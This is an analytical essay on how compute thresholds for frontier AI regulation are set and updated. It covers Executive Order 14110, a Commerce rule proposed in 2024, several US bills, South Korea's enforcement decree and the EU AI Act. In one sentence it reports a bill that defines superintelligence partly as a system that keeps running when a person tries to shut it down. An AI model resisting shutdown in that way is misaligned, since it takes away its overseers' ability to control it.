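The order required the Secretary to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general models that could perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts build biological weapons. Developers had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the trained model, and the results of adversarial tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

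Under Section 4.2(b) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Secretary of Commerce "shall define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions that determined which models and computing clusters were subject to reporting. She had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but she didn't need their approval. Until she set her own conditions, the order's interim thresholds applied. The reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological data. They also covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second whose machines were in a single data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

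A "set of technical conditions" is much broader than a number, so the Secretary could have, for example, added a benchmark or counted the compute that a model uses to answer questions. She could have exempted the hypothetical Heron by raising the general threshold and covered Wren by adding a test of biological knowledge, provided Wren had the tens of billions of parameters that the order's definition required. The order didn't specify whether the conditions should keep pace with frontier models or mark a constant level of danger, and it set no deadline for replacing the interim numbers.

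The interim thresholds were sensible because they let reporting begin before permanent ones were set. On 26 January 2024, less than three months after Biden signed the order, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers.

Section 4.2(c) of the order contained a second update power. It directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. The Secretary was to decide which models met that description and revise that decision as necessary. The interim test required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster of the kind described above, so a model trained on slower or scattered machines would not have met it.

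### The rule proposed in September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls and surveys of defence industries, proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. The rule would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly notifications covering activity planned for the next six months.

| Condition | Interim version, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
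|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Connections within a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |
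| A multiplication followed by an addition | Not specified | Counts as two operations |

The bureau had little reason yet to change the general threshold. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the 10^26 threshold was above the compute used to train all or virtually all models in use. It expected to update the conditions later and noted that updates might limit how many additional companies had to report, which suggests it was considering raising the threshold as training runs grew.

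Moving biological models to a separate survey was risky because the interim thresholds applied only until the Secretary defined her own. A final rule could therefore have ended the 10^23 threshold for these models before the survey was ready.

The bureau gave no reasons for its changes to the cluster test, though some are fairly easy to guess. Builders of AI clusters were already adopting 400-gigabit-per-second connections, so a threshold of 300 would probably have excluded older clusters while still covering the newest. Removing the single-site condition would have stopped an owner from avoiding the reporting requirement by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings.

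The words "without sparsity" affect which clusters meet the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Chip makers often advertise a speed with sparsity, which assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation. On many AI chips, this doubles the figure. For example, a cluster of 70,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second without sparsity and 2 × 10^15 with it, reaches 7 × 10^19 without sparsity and 1.4 × 10^20 with it. The proposed wording would have excluded this cluster, although the threshold was still 10^20.

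The rule that a multiplication and an addition count as two operations settled a similar question about models. A developer who counted each pair as one operation would have reported half as much compute, so a training run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would have been reported as 8 × 10^25. The bureau followed the industry's usual convention, which is also used in the rule of thumb that estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

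Another change in wording might have let some developers avoid reporting. The order covered a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which naturally includes all of its training, while the proposed rule covered "any AI model training run" above that figure. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 2 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning, the model was above the order's threshold. Under the proposed rule, the developer could have argued that these were two runs, both too small to report. The proposed rule also applied to any model above the threshold, whether or not it could do anything dangerous, so Heron's developer would have had to notify the bureau.

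The bureau invited comments until 11 October 2024 on the thresholds, how often companies should report, and how to store such sensitive information. An agency normally answers the main comments when it issues a final rule. Because the bureau never issued one, it never had to defend its thresholds against objections or explain the cluster changes.

### Why the power ended with the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy. The proposed reporting rule never became final.

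At fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about sevenfold while the order was in force. The order's general threshold still covered very little when it was revoked. Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's data, came out about four weeks later, although the order would have required a company training such a model before the revocation to report it.

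An executive order can delegate only powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), ruling that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. President Biden could not create a general power to regulate AI by executive order, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government ensure American industry can supply the country's defence.

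The Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what the industrial base can do. The Federal Register notice argued that AI models were becoming essential to military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. It said the government therefore needed to know who was building the most capable models, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them.

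This is a reasonable argument for asking military suppliers about their models. It is weaker for a company that sells a writing assistant to consumers, and an opponent could have argued that the government was using a wartime supply law to supervise AI safety. The best defence of the power was probably that it was narrow, because the bureau was only asking for information and promised to keep it confidential. But this also limited what any update could achieve. The Secretary could require more companies to report, but the reporting power did not let her delay a release or order a developer to make a model safer.

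The second update power, over cloud companies, relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act lets a president restrict certain foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

Trump's revocation ended Biden's instruction to use the Defense Production Act's information powers on AI developers and to keep the technical conditions up to date. A president can withdraw such an instruction at any time, without notice, public comment or a vote. The revocation did not repeal either statute, and President Obama had already delegated the Act's information powers to the Commerce Department in 2012, so the department could still survey AI companies for as long as Congress kept the Act in force. Congress renews most of it for limited periods, and the term running in 2023 was due to end on 30 September 2025.

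A final rule would have been harder to remove, since an agency usually has to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. The bureau took more than ten months to publish its proposal and then had only about 100 days between the end of the comment period and the change of president. Trump later signed his own order, which his successor will be able to revoke just as easily. It set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call in June 2026.

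### How much power Congress can give an agency

Congress could make an update power more durable by writing it into a statute. But the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which limits how much of it Congress can delegate.

The main limit comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), in which the Supreme Court required Congress to give an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow. The statute in that case let the president reset numbers, raising or lowering import duties within a limit to even out the costs of production at home and abroad. The Court upheld it because the aim was clear, even though the president chose the rates. The Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only twice, both times in 1935.

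In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court declined to tighten the test for delegating power to agencies, though many lawyers had expected it to. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" money from telephone companies to pay for service in poor and remote areas, and the commission reset the rate every quarter. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a rate or a numerical cap. The Court held, six to three, that the word "sufficient" was an adequate limit because it ruled out raising too little or too much. The dissenters objected mainly that the charge was a tax, a concern that applies less to a threshold that decides who must publish a safety report.

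The more power Congress delegates to an agency, the more guidance it must give. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court said that Congress needed to give substantial guidance for setting air-quality standards that affect the whole economy, but none for defining the small grain stores exempt from one set of rules. A compute threshold that covers a few dozen companies falls between the two.

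The major questions doctrine is a separate limit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress, not just vague or old wording, before it claims a power of great economic and political importance.

An older case, *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), is closer to the problem of an outdated threshold. The Clean Air Act required permits for sources that emitted 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. For greenhouse gases, those numbers would have covered a huge number of small buildings and businesses, so the Environmental Protection Agency used figures as high as 100,000 tons instead. The Court ruled that the agency could not replace clear numbers in a statute, even if they fit badly. By the same reasoning, a federal agency probably could not raise a statutory threshold of 10^26 without express permission.

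### Testing a sample clause

A clause that gave such permission might look like this:

> The Secretary may by regulation raise or lower the compute threshold in this Act. The Secretary shall set it at the level that best covers models presenting a catastrophic risk and excludes other models, and shall take into account changes in algorithmic efficiency and training cost. The Secretary shall review the threshold every two years.

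This clause would very likely satisfy the intelligible principle test because its aim limits the Secretary in both directions, much as the word "sufficient" did in *Consumers' Research*, and it lists what she must consider. A clause that let her change the number "as she sees fit" would be far easier to challenge.

The major questions doctrine shouldn't be a serious obstacle either, because the clause names the threshold and expressly allows the Secretary to change it. The risk would be greater if the change were larger or the duties heavier. If the law also let her suspend models and she lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^22, thousands of developers could argue that Congress never meant to give her control over most of the industry. Congress could avoid this by adding a limit, such as a floor of 10^24.

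The verb used to grant an update power also matters. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a power to "modify" a requirement allowed only moderate changes. A tenfold change in a compute threshold may be moderate given how fast training runs grow, but it sounds large. A power to "raise or lower" the threshold would avoid the argument over whether a change is moderate.

Even if the clause passes the constitutional tests, no single compute figure can cover every dangerous model and exclude every harmless one, so somebody could show that any number the Secretary chose failed the statutory aim. A court would probably accept a reasoned compromise, but the Secretary would need to publish evidence for it, and her successor would need more evidence to change it again.

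### Update clauses in the federal bills

Congress had not enacted a compute threshold for AI developers by late November 2026, but several bills would create one.

| Bill | Threshold | Who could change it | What Congress would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | 10^26 operations | The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition | Pass a joint resolution approving it |
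| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, draft of June 2026 | 10^26 operations, plus revenue tests of $50 million and $500 million | The definitions give no agency this power | Pass a new statute |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending tests for the heavier duties | An Under Secretary of Commerce, but only upwards | Nothing for an increase, a new statute for a decrease |

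The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models covered, including one that replaces the compute threshold with a test of what models can do. The new definition would take effect only if both chambers passed a joint resolution approving it and the president signed it or Congress overrode a veto.

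That is the same process as passing a law. The bill contains no fast track, so a resolution could sit in committee, and ending debate on it in the Senate would normally take 60 votes. The Secretary's proposal would improve on the advice from California's Department of Technology by arriving as finished legal text, but it would otherwise leave the legislature in much the same position.

Congress can't use the EU's objection procedure, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Congress can still overturn an agency's rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, but only by a joint resolution that goes to the president, who will rarely sign one against a rule from his own administration.

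The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had fixed numbers in its definitions. Their July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would instead let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security increase the compute, revenue and spending figures. Every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review these figures and publish a decision, with reasons, on whether an increase was warranted.

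The standard for setting the numbers is close to the one in the sample clause. The Under Secretary must aim to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and must consider algorithmic efficiency. Improved efficiency is the main reason to lower a threshold, but the bill allows only increases. If a review found that a model like Wren had become dangerous at 4 × 10^24 operations, the Under Secretary could publish the finding but would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold. It's also unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase.

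An increase in the threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication of the final regulation. Because an increase can only remove duties, companies would not need this time to prepare for new ones. The delay would mostly keep developers like Heron's under the law for another six months, during which the largest training runs would roughly double.

Some other proposals don't use a compute threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its training-cost test, like the one in New York's first version, would weaken as computing became cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill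 to ban superintelligence that defines it by what a system can do, such as speeding up AI research or continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. This definition has no number to go out of date, but a developer can't check before training whether a system will meet it.

None of these bills seems likely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act had gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November, and its sponsors could reintroduce it in the new Congress.

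The July version of Rep. Trahan's bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas it covers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. If the Under Secretary then raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, a developer whose model was trained with 3 × 10^26 would lose its federal duties, and the states probably couldn't replace them. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let state laws survive if they are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that version the same developer would still have duties in all three states, so a mistaken federal increase would do less damage. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month, so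 it is uncertain whether the revised bill keeps the update clause.

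## Thresholds left to decrees and secondary rules in Asia

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but leaves the government to set that amount by presidential decree. The EU's AI Act, the state laws and the Biden order all set an initial threshold themselves, even where an official could later change it. A statute like South Korea's, which defines the duties but leaves the executive much of the decision about who has them, is often called a framework law.

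Vietnam, Taiwan and Japan have also passed AI laws that leave important details to the executive, and China regulates AI mainly through ministerial measures. South Korea is the only one of the five known to use a compute threshold.

### What the Korean Act leaves to the government

Article 32, as translated by Park (2026) in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, applies to any AI system whose cumulative training compute is at least "the standard prescribed by Presidential Decree". The business responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. It must also send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, who decides the detailed methods and publishes them in a notice.

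Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the drafts the ministry issued in 2025 formed a hierarchy of Act, decree, notices and guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding. Rules at higher levels are harder to change. The compute figure is in the decree, so changing it requires cabinet approval, but the minister can change what companies have to document and when they have to file it by issuing a new notice.

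The Act also leaves its definition of "high-impact AI" partly open. The term covers systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in ten listed areas, such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. A final item on the list lets the government add areas by decree, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

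### The three conditions in the decree

The President signed the Enforcement Decree on 21 January 2026, and it took effect with the Act the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). Article 24(1) of the decree, as Park describes it, has three conditions:

- The system's cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP.
- The system uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
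- The system's level of risk could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

A system must meet all three criteria. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* joins them with "and", and Park treats the last two as additional to the compute figure.

The Ministry of Science and ICT explained in its November 2025 announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that it had chosen a threshold of 10^26 operations in light of foreign rules and advances in technology. It cited the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26, and took the higher one. An English translation of the announcement gives the figure as operations "per second", but Article 32 clearly refers to a total.

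The two extra conditions limit over-capture better than a compute threshold alone. The hypothetical Heron would meet the compute condition but would probably fail the other two, so its developer would have no duties under Article 32. Wren stays outside the law because its compute was only 4 × 10^24. But the government could lower the compute figure to 10^24 and rely on the risk condition to exclude the many harmless models above it. This would cover Wren but not Heron, provided that Wren counted as state-of-the-art.

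These conditions are harder for a company to apply than a numerical threshold. "State-of-the-art" also changes meaning as other companies improve their models. If competitors overtake a leading system, its developer could argue that the duties no longer apply, and Article 32 doesn't settle the point. A company can ask the ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact AI, which generally takes 30 days and at most 60, but Article 32 has no equivalent procedure.

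The government's power to add the conditions is also debatable. South Korea's constitution allows presidential decrees on matters that a statute delegates within a specific scope, and Article 32 delegates only a standard for compute. A court could find that the government narrowed a duty that the National Assembly had tied to compute alone. But the companies covered have no reason to sue, since the extra conditions can only help them, and a campaign group would struggle to show that the decree had harmed it directly.

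### How the drafts changed

The ministry began work on the decree in January 2025 with a task force of about 80 experts and published a first draft on 8 September. That draft already had the 10^26 figure but left further criteria to a ministerial notice, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Baker Botts read the drafts as covering systems above 10^26 "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk, which would have let the ministry include a system with less compute. Little in the Act supports that reading.

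The formal comment period ran for 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December. The November draft described the extra criteria loosely, as risk factors the government could add even for systems above the figure. The final decree has both conditions in its own text, so changing them now takes a cabinet decision.

The government also changed a test for foreign companies, which must appoint a representative in South Korea if they meet any one of four conditions. Three are numerical: total revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million Korean users. The fourth condition in the November draft was that the ministry had asked the company for documents about an incident, but the final version requires that the company has been fined under the Act. Because the ministry suspended fines for at least the first year, no company was likely to meet that condition in 2026.

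### A threshold with nobody above it

When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Park agrees that no Korean model had reached 10^26 but thinks a few American ones probably had. He cites March 2026 projections by Epoch AI of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5, though he calls such forecasts speculative.

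He is right to be cautious, because the estimate for GPT-4.5 is about six times Epoch's earlier rough figure of 6.4 × 10^25, and South Korea's threshold falls between them. If the projection for Grok 4 is roughly correct, though, the government must have thought that the model failed one of the other conditions, most likely the one about risk. In that case, officials' judgement of what counts as a broad and significant impact was already limiting the law's scope more than the compute threshold was.

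The consequences of being covered are mild for now. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. After that, it can fine a company only for ignoring an order to correct a problem, up to a maximum of 30 million won, or about $20,000. New York's maximum for a first violation is 50 times as large. But the ministry can also order a company to suspend its service, which could cost far more than the fine.

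### Changing the number

General Korean law determines how the government amends a presidential decree:

1. The ministry drafts the amendment and consults other ministries.
2. It publishes the draft for comment, normally for at least 40 days.
3. If the change would create or tighten a regulation, the Regulatory Reform Committee reviews it.
4. The Ministry of Government Legislation checks the draft's legality and wording.
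5. The cabinet approves it.
6. The President signs it, and the government publishes it in the official gazette.

The National Assembly doesn't vote on decrees. One of its committees can tell the ministry that a decree conflicts with the Act, but the Assembly can overrule the decree only by passing a law. The European Parliament, by contrast, can block a delegated act with a single vote. Lowering the compute figure would take slightly more work than raising it because of the third step.

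The South Korean government has already gone through this process twice. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a revision that the ministry published for comment in May 2026, and MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports its approval in July.

| Decree | Comment period opened | Signed or approved | Start date | Days from opening to start | Growth of the largest training run at 5× a year |
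|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decree | 12 November 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 | 71 | 1.4× |
| First revision | 21 May 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 61 | 1.3× |

These times exclude drafting, which took about ten months for the original decree. Changing one number should be much faster, so the whole process would probably take three to four months, roughly half the time the European Commission needs for a delegated act. If the ministry started in January 2027, a new figure could be in force by May, at least seven months before California could realistically change its own by an ordinary bill.

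The July revision doesn't appear to have changed the compute figure. It mostly concerned support for the AI industry and public purchasing of AI products, but it also expanded the legal definition of "AI-vulnerable groups", whose views the government must take into account when it makes policy. The May draft added job seekers, farmers, fishers, women returning from career breaks, and employees of small firms outside the capital region. So the government can update a definition by decree within months of the law taking effect. But it had a deadline for this revision, because an amendment to the Act was due to take effect on 21 July, whereas Article 32 sets no date for reviewing the compute figure.

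### Vietnam, Taiwan, Japan and China

Vietnam's legislature passed a digital technology law with AI provisions on 14 June 2025, and on 10 December it passed an AI law that replaced those provisions. The earlier provisions were in force for two months from 1 January 2026. The new law classifies systems as high, medium or low risk and doesn't rely on training compute. It leaves the government to set the details of the classification and the Prime Minister to issue a list of high-risk systems.

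Taiwan's legislature passed its AI basic act on 23 December 2025. The act consists mostly of principles and instructions to government bodies and has no fines for companies. The Ministry of Digital Affairs must develop a framework for classifying risks, which other agencies can use to write rules for their own sectors. A compute threshold could only come from those later rules.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has little need for a threshold because it doesn't impose heavier duties on developers of larger models. Park describes it as a "soft law" approach based on government guidance and cooperation. Businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, but it can't fine anyone under the act. The act left a national plan and a set of guidelines to be written later, and the cabinet approved the plan in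 December 2025.

China has no general AI law, and Park thinks the government is unlikely to adopt the one a group of scholars proposed in 2024. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration and other ministries have issued separate measures for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content. The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment, whatever its training compute.

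National technical standards set many of the numbers. A 2024 standard for generative AI, for example, called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. The standards committee can revise these figures without changing the ministerial measures. The figures determine how much work a provider has to do, but not which providers the measures cover.

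| | What the law leaves open | Who decides it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The compute figure | The President, with cabinet approval | Decided: 10^26 FLOP and two further conditions |
| Vietnam | Details of the risk levels and the list of high-risk systems | The government and the Prime Minister | Uncertain |
| Taiwan | Risk classification and rules for each sector | Ministry of Digital Affairs and other agencies | No compute threshold known, progress on the rest uncertain |
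| Japan | National plan and guidelines | The cabinet and its AI headquarters | Decided, with no compute threshold |
| China (no general AI law) | How general laws on cybersecurity and data apply to AI | Ministries and standards committees | Decided for several uses of AI, with no compute threshold known |

### Knowing the duty before knowing who has it

The drawback of a framework law is that companies can know the duties long before they know whether those duties apply to them. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) points out that the Act's text had been available for more than a year but gave "scant detail" on the entities covered.

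| Rule | Final text | Start date | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 366 |
| South Korea, Enforcement Decree | 21 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 | 1 |
| Vietnam, AI law | 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 81 |
| China, recommendation algorithms | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 60 |
| China, deepfakes | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 46 |
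| China, generative AI services | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 36 |
| China, labelling | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 178 |

Suppose a company was planning in March 2025 to train a system with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offer it in South Korea a year later. The system would exceed the threshold if the government chose the EU's figure, but not if it chose the American one. The company would have had to wait six months for a draft and another four for the final decree, which came one day before the duties began. Korean law normally requires at least 30 days between publishing a decree that imposes duties and applying it, unless there is an urgent reason.

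The short notice did little harm in practice. The 10^26 figure stayed the same from the September draft onwards, so companies had more than four months to prepare for it, and the grace period gave them at least another year. Vietnam's law similarly gives systems already in use when it took effect 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. But a grace period only delays the penalties, without settling which companies will be covered when it ends. In South Korea, that still depends on two vague conditions.

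### Objections and replies

Some of the industry's complaints were about the threshold. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, called compute thresholds a "blunt" obligation and argued for judging systems by their performance. The decree's two extra conditions are a small step towards that. CCIA (2025), an American trade association for technology companies, asked for more precise definitions, but the two conditions made the threshold less precise. South Korean start-ups complained about the Act's burden and admitted knowing little about its requirements, though none is likely to train a system with 10^26 FLOP soon.

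In April 2025 Jeonga Hwang, a member of the National Assembly and a former scientist, introduced a bill to delay enforcement for three years, but it failed to win support in committee. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, urged caution about any postponement, and the ministry chose the shorter grace period instead.

Civil society groups had nearly the opposite worry. The government and industry argued that AI was at an early stage and that regulation could follow gradually. An article published by APC, an international digital rights network, replied that public bodies and businesses already use AI widely in recruitment, where a rejected applicant may have no way to detect bias. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP does not protect that applicant, because a hiring system that uses a tiny fraction of that compute can still discriminate.

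Park's account suggests that the ministry's interpretation of "user" matters more to a job applicant than anything in Article 32. Suppose an employer buys hiring software from a developer and uses it to reject an applicant. Under the EU's AI Act, both the developer and the employer have duties meant to protect people like her. The Korean Act mostly protects "users" of AI, and the ministry's guidelines treat the employer as the user, so most of the duties protect the company that rejected her. The ministry chose this interpretation to avoid burdening businesses across the whole economy. It needed only a guideline to do so, not a vote in the National Assembly or a cabinet decision.

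Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, replied to critics in January 2026 that the Act was a starting point. "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect," he told reporters, and he promised to help smaller companies with their problems through a support centre. The government has since accepted that some of the flaws need new legislation, and its AI action plan calls for amendments to the Act. Park chaired the group whose draft became the model for the relevant part of that plan, so he isn't a neutral observer of it. But his main criticism is hard to dismiss. The ministry could change who had to protect whom without amending the Act, and correcting the result now requires a vote in the National Assembly.

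## Rebuttable presumptions and official guidance

South Korea's ministry used a guideline to settle whom the AI Basic Act protects, and the European Commission has used one to largely settle whom the EU's AI Act covers. The EU Act's compute threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, but passing it creates only a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that stands unless the company disproves it. The Act also doesn't specify which compute counts towards the total. The Commission can therefore change the law's reach without a delegated act, either for one model by accepting a company's rebuttal or for all models by issuing guidance on which compute counts.

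### How a provider notifies and objects

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, so the deadline may pass before the model exists. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate. A provider whose estimate falls short of 10^25 must keep counting, because later training could take the model past the threshold.

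Article 52(2) lets the provider argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk even though it meets the requirement. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider sends its arguments with the notification. They should include test scores, or forecasts of scores if training isn't finished.
2. The Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The burden of proof is on the provider.
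3. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends a draft decision, and the provider can reply and see the file.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives reasons.

Objecting doesn't suspend the duties, and neither Article 52 nor the guidelines give the Commission a deadline. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

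A provider's most promising argument is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities because it doesn't match the most advanced models. The European Commission expects the level of capability required to rise, so a provider would have a better case for the same model in 2027 than in 2023, though the threshold hasn't changed. Pointing to safeguards won't work, because in the Commission's view, managing a model's risks well doesn't remove them.

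Rebuttal exempts some models that the threshold should not have captured, but only if their providers ask. If more than a hundred models pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, as GovAI forecasts, most of them will be well behind the frontier. Exemptions would then have to become the norm, even though the rule allows them only "exceptionally".

The timing is also awkward. A provider has to submit its arguments with its notification, often based on forecasts, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that date. If the model falls behind two years later, its provider, like the hypothetical Egret's, has no clear procedure for leaving the category. Only providers whose models the Commission designated by decision can request reassessment, and after a refusal they must wait another six months before asking again.

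### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP by decision. Alerts from the scientific panel can prompt a designation, and the panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The designation criteria in Annex XIII include scalability and access to tools, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The provider's extra duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision.

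Under a separate rule, the Commission can also designate models whose providers should have notified it and didn't. In that case, the duties date back to when the model first met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

The Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII only if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, might have qualified at release because it beat Grok-3 on tests. The hypothetical Wren is a harder case because it gives expert help with biological weapons but is probably mediocre at most other things and may have few users. The Commission could argue that one dangerous ability is enough, but Wren's developer would reply that the Act requires equivalence to the most advanced models and that danger alone doesn't meet that test. The power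 therefore seems better suited to advanced models trained with relatively little compute than to dangerous models that are otherwise less capable.

The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explained in April 2026 how to submit notifications and reassessment requests. It announced no designations, successful rebuttals or revisions of the guidelines, and no such announcement appears to have followed by early December. The Commission may have made decisions it hasn't announced. The Act requires a public list of systemic-risk models, but a model whose provider successfully rebutted the presumption would simply be missing from it.

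The AI Office treats some providers as having systemic-risk models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office asked those providers additional questions when it sent its first formal requests in August 2026. But the providers could have entered the category by notifying the Commission themselves, so the questions aren't evidence that the Commission has designated anyone.

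### A threshold that appears nowhere in the Act

The Act's basic duties apply to every "general-purpose AI model". The legal definition requires "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of tasks well, but sets no numerical threshold. A recital adds that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission turned this into a compute threshold, then changed it before finalizing its guidelines.

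The first version is in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened for comment on 22 April 2025.

| | Consultation paper, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^22 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP |
| What the model generates | Text or images | Text or speech, images from text, or video from text |
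| Effect | A rebuttable presumption | An "indicative criterion", with exceptions in both directions |
| A provider's own later training | Creates a new model if it uses more than a third of the relevant threshold | Remains part of the same model |

The Commission published the final version on 18 July, so the tenfold change took 87 days. It explained that several of the small models behind the lower figure were unrepresentative because academic or non-profit groups had trained them only for research. It relied instead on eight widely used models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, seven of which took about 10^23 FLOP or more to train.

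By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. So this threshold depends mostly on how much text developers use to train small models. If that amount keeps growing, the Commission can raise the threshold again in a new version of the guidelines, and neither Parliament nor the Council could vote to block it.

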